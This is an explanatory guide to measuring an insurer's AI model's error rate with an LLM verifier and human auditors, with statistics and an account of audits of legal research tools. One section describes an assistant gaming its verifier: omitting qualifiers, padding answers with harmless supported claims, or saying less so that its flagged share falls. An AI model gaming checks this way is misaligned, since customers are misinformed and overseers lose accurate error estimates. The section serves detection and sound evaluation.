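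The insurer can best tell whether a verifier related to the assistant misses more faults by testing both it and an unrelated one on real faults. Auditors can collect these from the assistant's answers without seeing any verifier's verdict, and the insurer can then compare how many each verifier detects. Planted faults can't replace real ones because a person or another model chose them, and they may not be the kind that the assistant tends to make and related models tend to miss. If the related verifier detects as many real faults as the unrelated one, the insurer has little reason to avoid it.

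This test needs human labels that no model has influenced. The insurer can hand most of the reading to a verifier, but it has to keep enough auditors to produce those labels, decide what counts as support, and review the assistant's claims that could cost a customer money.

### A validation protocol

The insurer can test a verifier in six steps:

1. Fix the versions of the documents, the rule of support, the splitter and the verifier, including its prompt and threshold.
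2. Draw claims at random from real conversations, whether or not the verifier flagged them. Keep the claims used for tuning the verifier separate from those used for testing it.
3. Have two auditors label each claim independently, without seeing the verifier's verdict or each other's. Each auditor records the passage relied on and any assumption made.
4. Calculate how well the auditors agree before they discuss anything.
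5. Have a third auditor settle the disagreements, still without the verifier's verdicts. This step is called adjudication.
6. Compare the verifier with the settled labels, separately for each type of fault.

The random sample matters because a sample of flagged claims contains none of the faults that the verifier missed. If real faults of some type are too rare, the insurer can add planted ones, but it should report those results separately.

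The third auditor shouldn't have to reach a verdict on every claim. If the first two auditors both have defensible readings, the third can mark the claim "ambiguous", and the insurer can then clarify its rule. The original labels should stay on file, because the adjudicated labels alone don't show how hard the task was.

Once the labels are settled, the insurer can reveal the verifier's verdicts and re-examine the claims on which it and the auditors disagree. Some of the auditors' labels will be wrong. A new auditor should review a mixture of disputed and undisputed claims without knowing which are which, so that labels aren't corrected only in the verifier's favour. The insurer should then report the results using both the original and the revised labels. If the choice between two verifiers depends on which labels are used, the test hasn't shown which verifier is better.

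Suppose that, in the last step, the settled labels include 60 unsupported claims:

| Type of fault | Faults found by auditors | Detected by the verifier | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or date | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Detail that isn't in the documents | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Lost qualifier, such as "most" | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 60 | 45 | 75% |

The verifier's overall rate is 75 percent, but it rarely noticed a missing "most" in the ten cases that tested for one. Ten cases are too few to measure this rate well, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. The insurer needs more examples of this type before it relies on the verifier.

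The comparison also needs separate false-alarm rates for close restatements, free paraphrases and claims that rest on two passages. Misleading suggestions and omissions need their own samples, because auditors have to judge the whole answer to find them instead of a single claim.

The insurer could also put its settled borderline cases in the verifier's prompt as worked examples, provided that it removes them from the test set. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved almost every model they tested, and raised o1's macro-F1 from 85.4 to 88.7. They suspect that instructions alone can't cover all the edge cases.

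Having two auditors label each of 400 claims takes about 53 hours of auditors' time at four minutes per label, before adjudication. The insurer should rerun the saved test set whenever the verifier, its prompt or the splitter changes. It needs to label a new sample only when the documents or the assistant change, because the assistant may then start making different mistakes.

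## Turning verdicts into an error rate and a decision

The insurer has now measured the verifier's detection and false-alarm rates against its own auditors. It still doesn't know how often the assistant misinforms customers, or what to do when the verifier flags an answer.

### Sampling real conversations

The insurer needs a random sample of conversations to measure how often the assistant makes mistakes. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a customer who believes a wrong deadline has no reason to complain until the insurer rejects their claim.

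Suppose the assistant holds 10,000 conversations a month, and 1,000 of them concern deadlines or large sums. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of these high-risk conversations. The insurer can instead draw 200 from the high-risk group and 200 from the rest, as long as it sorts the conversations before anybody judges the answers. It then has to weight each group by its real share. If auditors find faults in 24 of the high-risk conversations (12 percent) and 4 of the others (2 percent), the overall rate is

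0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.0%

Dividing all 28 faults by 400 would give 7 percent, which is far too high an estimate of the overall error rate. The extra high-risk conversations make the overall estimate slightly less precise, but they give a much better estimate of the error rate where mistakes hurt customers most.

The insurer should count by conversation because claims within a conversation aren't independent. An assistant that gives the wrong deadline in its first reply will probably repeat it in the third. A standard formula divides the actual number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* to get the effective number, where *m* is the number of claims in each conversation and *r* is the correlation between their faults. With six claims per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, 600 claims give the insurer only as much information as 240 independent ones.

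### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are unsupported, and the verifier has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |

Only about one flag in four is correct. The verifier wrongly flags a small share of the supported claims, but supported claims outnumber unsupported ones 49 to 1.

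The flags are still useful. At four minutes per claim, auditors could read all 650 flagged claims in about 43 hours and find 160 faults. Finding that many by reading claims at random would take about 530 hours. But the share of claims flagged, 6.5 percent, is more than three times the true error rate.

### Recovering the true rate

The insurer can calculate the true rate from the flagged share if it knows the verifier's two error rates. Let π be the true share of unsupported claims, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The flagged share *p* consists of detected faults and false alarms:

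*p* = *d*π + *f*(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The estimated share of unsupported claims depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. With the same 650 flags, the estimate would be 3.3 percent if that rate were 4 percent, and 0.7 percent if it were 6 percent. Raising the detection rate from 70 to 90 percent lowers the estimate only from 2.3 to 1.8 percent.

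The insurer knows both rates only from a test set, so it has to include their uncertainty. These approximate intervals treat the claims as independent:

| How the insurer knows the verifier's rates | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly (never true in practice) | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| From 100 unsupported and 4,000 supported claims | 0.9% to 3.1% |
| From 100 unsupported and 400 supported claims | 0% to 4.9% |

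With the smallest test set, the insurer can't rule out that the assistant makes no mistakes, even though the verifier has checked 10,000 claims. When mistakes are rare, labelling additional supported claims narrows the interval most.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, shows how to allow for dependence as well. A model had judged whether pairs of review items were similar. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, and took all the pairs from each. They also drew new values for the model's two error rates, then applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. The insurer can do the same with conversations in place of papers.

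The correction assumes that the verifier's rates are the same in the test set and in real use. If the verifier detects most wrong numbers but few missing qualifiers, its detection rate will fall when the assistant starts omitting qualifiers more often. The detection rate and the flag rate must also use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about a judge of transaction agents, warns against combining a detection rate for patterns of faults with a flag rate for single turns. That judge reported no faults in one batch, and the paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true fault rate without independent human labels.

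### Prediction-powered inference

The insurer can avoid relying on old error rates by having auditors label a random sample of the current month's claims. Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces to work by Angelopoulos and others in 2023, combines such a sample with automatic verdicts on many more claims. For an error rate, the estimate is

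auditors' rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the sample)

In the original method λ is 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data, so that a weak verifier counts for less.

Suppose auditors label 1,000 claims and find 24 unsupported (2.4 percent). The verifier flags 7.0 percent of this sample and 6.5 percent of 10,000 other claims. The sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious claims than usual, so the method lowers the auditors' figure. The margins below are those to expect from the verifier in the earlier example:

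| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' labels alone | 2.4% | ±0.9 points |
| Original method, λ = 1 | 1.9% | ±1.5 points |
| Tuned method, λ = 0.22 | 2.3% | ±0.8 points |

The original method does worse than ignoring the verifier, because the many false alarms add more noise than the extra claims remove. With the tuned method, 1,000 human labels give an estimate only as precise as about 1,200 would alone. With a verifier that had 95 percent detection and 0.5 percent false alarms, they would be equivalent to about 3,100. For rare faults, automatic verdicts can therefore substitute for human labels only if the verifier raises very few false alarms.

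The insurer can apply the same formula to whole conversations, which deals with the dependence between claims.

### From claims to answers

A rate of 2 percent per claim sounds low, but customers read whole answers. If an answer makes six independent claims, the chance that at least one is unsupported is

1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

In a conversation with three such answers, the chance is about 30 percent.

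Real faults tend to cluster, which lowers these figures. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured both rates for eight systems that search legal texts before answering. Each system combined one of two search methods, BM25 or E5, with one of four language models, and answered questions on the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code. The last column shows what independent faults would produce, calculated from the published averages:

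| System and text | Claims per answer | Faulty claims | Faulty answers | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| BM25 and GPT-4, GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 33% |
| E5 and Llama 3.1 8B, GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 60% |
| BM25 and Llama 3.1 8B, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% | 70% |

In 15 of the 16 combinations of system and text, fewer answers were faulty than would be expected if faults in claims were independent. The simple formula is therefore useful as a warning, but it usually overestimates the share of faulty answers. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest rate of faulty claims on the GDPR, yet one in five of its answers contained a fault, partly because they were so long.

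The labels behind these figures may have problems. For some systems, the published share of answers with a contradicted claim is higher than the share with any unsupported claim, which is impossible if both shares use the same labels. An insurer should count faulty answers directly from its own sample.

### What a sample without faults proves

Suppose auditors read 300 independent claims and find no faults. If the true fault rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The insurer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. The rule of three generalizes this result. After *n* independent checks without a fault, the 95 percent upper limit is about 3/*n*.

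An upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate doesn't justify the statement "every claim our assistant makes follows from our documents". At a rate of 1 percent, 10,000 claims would include 100 unsupported ones. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require checking 30,000 claims, or about 2,000 hours of reading, and finding no faults. Even that result would only support the statement "fewer than one claim in 10,000 is unsupported".

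The rule also assumes that auditors notice every fault. If they catch 90 percent, the limit after 300 claims rises to about 1.1 percent. If the 300 claims come from 50 conversations, they aren't independent, so it is safer to count conversations instead. This gives a limit of about 6 percent for the share of conversations with a fault.

The insurer can use the rule to decide whether to release a new version of the assistant. Suppose it will accept a critical fault, such as a wrong deadline, in at most one conversation in 200. Auditors then need to check about 600 randomly chosen conversations and find no such fault. If the insurer wants to allow one such fault in the sample, they need to check about 950. It must choose the sample size and the number of faults allowed beforehand, because adding conversations until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

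### Checking before or after sending

An audit measures the error rate only after customers have read the answers. A live check can stop a wrong answer before the customer sees it, but it makes everyone wait.

Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, measured both accuracy and delay for 14 checking methods. They took answers to legal questions that professionals had verified, and had GPT-4o make subtle changes to create unsupported versions. These are five of the results:

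| Method | Macro-F1 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between sentences | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one prompt | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| DeepEval, extracting and comparing claims | 0.77 | 26.1 |
| RefChecker with Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.39 | 61.9 |

The slowest of these five methods was also the least accurate, and DeepEval took twelve times as long as GPT-4o to get almost the same score. The ranking may not hold for an insurer, because the models are old and GPT-4o was tested on faults it had inserted itself. The comparison is still worth repeating, because a two-second delay is acceptable in a chat but 26 seconds is probably too long.

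False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the verifier with 80 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms checks 1,000 answers with six independent claims each, and one flagged claim is enough to stop an answer. It stops 332 answers, of which 97 are faulty and 235 are sound, and lets through 668, of which 17 are faulty. The percentage of answers reaching customers that are faulty falls from 11.4 to 2.5, but the check also stops about a quarter of the sound answers.

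The insurer could limit live checks to claims about deadlines, amounts and eligibility, and leave the rest to a nightly audit. It could also send flagged claims to a slower, more accurate verifier before blocking any of them. An audit can use methods too slow for a chat, and it can still help customers who were given a wrong deadline if the insurer contacts them while they still have time to file.

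When a live check stops an answer, there are four things the system can do:

| Response | When it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the answer | The verifier has identified a wrong claim and the right passage | The revision adds a new fault |
| Quote the source | One passage settles the question | The quotation omits an exception |
| Refuse | The documents don't settle the question | The customer gets no help, though an answer exists |
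| Hand over to a person | A mistake would be costly, or the passages conflict | Delay and staff costs |

Either revising the assistant's claim "you have a month to file" or quoting (D) instead would work. In the laptop example, quoting only (A) would repeat the misleading answer, so the quotation has to include (B).

The system should limit the number of revisions. Suppose the assistant keeps repeating the same fault and the verifier misses it 20 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that the fault gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Real verdicts on similar drafts are less independent, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that a draft the verifier misjudges will get through. After one failed revision, a claim about money or deadlines should go to a person.

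### Tuning an assistant to please its verifier

The same problem arises on a larger scale when an insurer uses the verifier's verdicts to improve the assistant. The insurer might train the model on answers that passed, rewrite the instructions until fewer answers fail, or generate several drafts and send the one with the highest score. All of these methods remove only the faults that the verifier can detect.

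Suppose 10,000 claims include 100 wrong numbers and 100 missing qualifiers, and the verifier detects 93 percent of the wrong numbers and 20 percent of the missing qualifiers. It finds 113 faults. If tuning corrects exactly those, 87 remain, and 80 of them are missing qualifiers. The assistant has improved, but the verifier detects none of the remaining faults, so correcting the flagged share with the old detection rate would give an estimated error rate near zero when the true rate is 0.87 percent.

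Tuning the assistant could also create faults. Leaving out the word "most" makes an answer shorter and more confident, which customers may rate highly, and this verifier seldom flags the omission. The assistant can also learn to pass the check by adding harmless claims that raise the percentage supported, or by saying less, which is why FACTS Grounding rejects empty answers.

The insurer should therefore keep some human-labelled conversations out of all tuning, and measure the verifier's detection rate again on fresh answers after each round. It should also track omissions, refusals and answer length. If the flagged share falls but the error rate found by auditors doesn't, the assistant has learned to pass the verifier's checks without making fewer errors.

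### An audit of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?*, a published audit by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), shows how much an error rate depends on the questions and definitions used to measure it. The audit tested products that search legal databases before answering. The products' makers had advertised them as avoiding invented answers, or as providing "hallucination-free" linked citations.

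The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a jurisdiction or date. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand in spring 2024 and graded the answers themselves.

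The graders judged each answer as a whole. An answer was *hallucinated* if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. It was *accurate* if it was correct and its key statements cited valid authority. Refusals and correct answers without citations were *incomplete*. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.77.

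| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to give a full answer. When it did answer directly, it hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a fault.

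The causes of the hallucinations also differed. Poor search contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, while reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's. One Westlaw answer stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. United States*. One Lexis+ AI answer presented a decision as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

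Magesh and colleagues judged whether answers were true as well as whether they were supported, and they counted a source only if it was valid law for the question. An answer that faithfully repeated an overruled case from the database would fail, so their rates aren't the rates of unsupported claims that an insurer would measure.

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw product. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that critics called the comparison unfair because Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and checklists. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that it hadn't built that product for researching primary law. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw product three times. Once they had access, they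 added it and found that it hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard. They wanted to test whether the products had eliminated hallucinations, and one clear case is enough to show that they hadn't. They don't estimate the rate in ordinary use, and they add that only the vendors know what customers ask.

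Both figures could therefore be right for the questions each was based on. But outsiders can check only the researchers' figure, because the researchers released a random half of their questions, answers and grades, while Thomson Reuters gave only a summary.

LexisNexis' product chief objected to the definition, telling LawNext that the study used a wider meaning of "hallucination" and that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says the company promises "not perfection" but that all linked citations are free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool would meet that standard if it linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every reply. LexisNexis also pointed out that it had released a new version in late April, after the tests.

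Later tests don't settle the dispute. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) had lawyers and law librarians grade answers to 200 questions without knowing who had written them. Four AI products scored 79 to 81 percent for accuracy, against 71 percent for lawyers working without AI, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, and a third large vendor withdrew before publication, which Vals AI allows. The published results may therefore favour products that did well.

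Thomson Reuters has since tested its newer product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 long tasks. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that lawyers preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40 percent of the tasks, but gives no hallucination rate.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions against applying the 2024 rates to current products. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found that a brief a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that the lawyer should have checked them.
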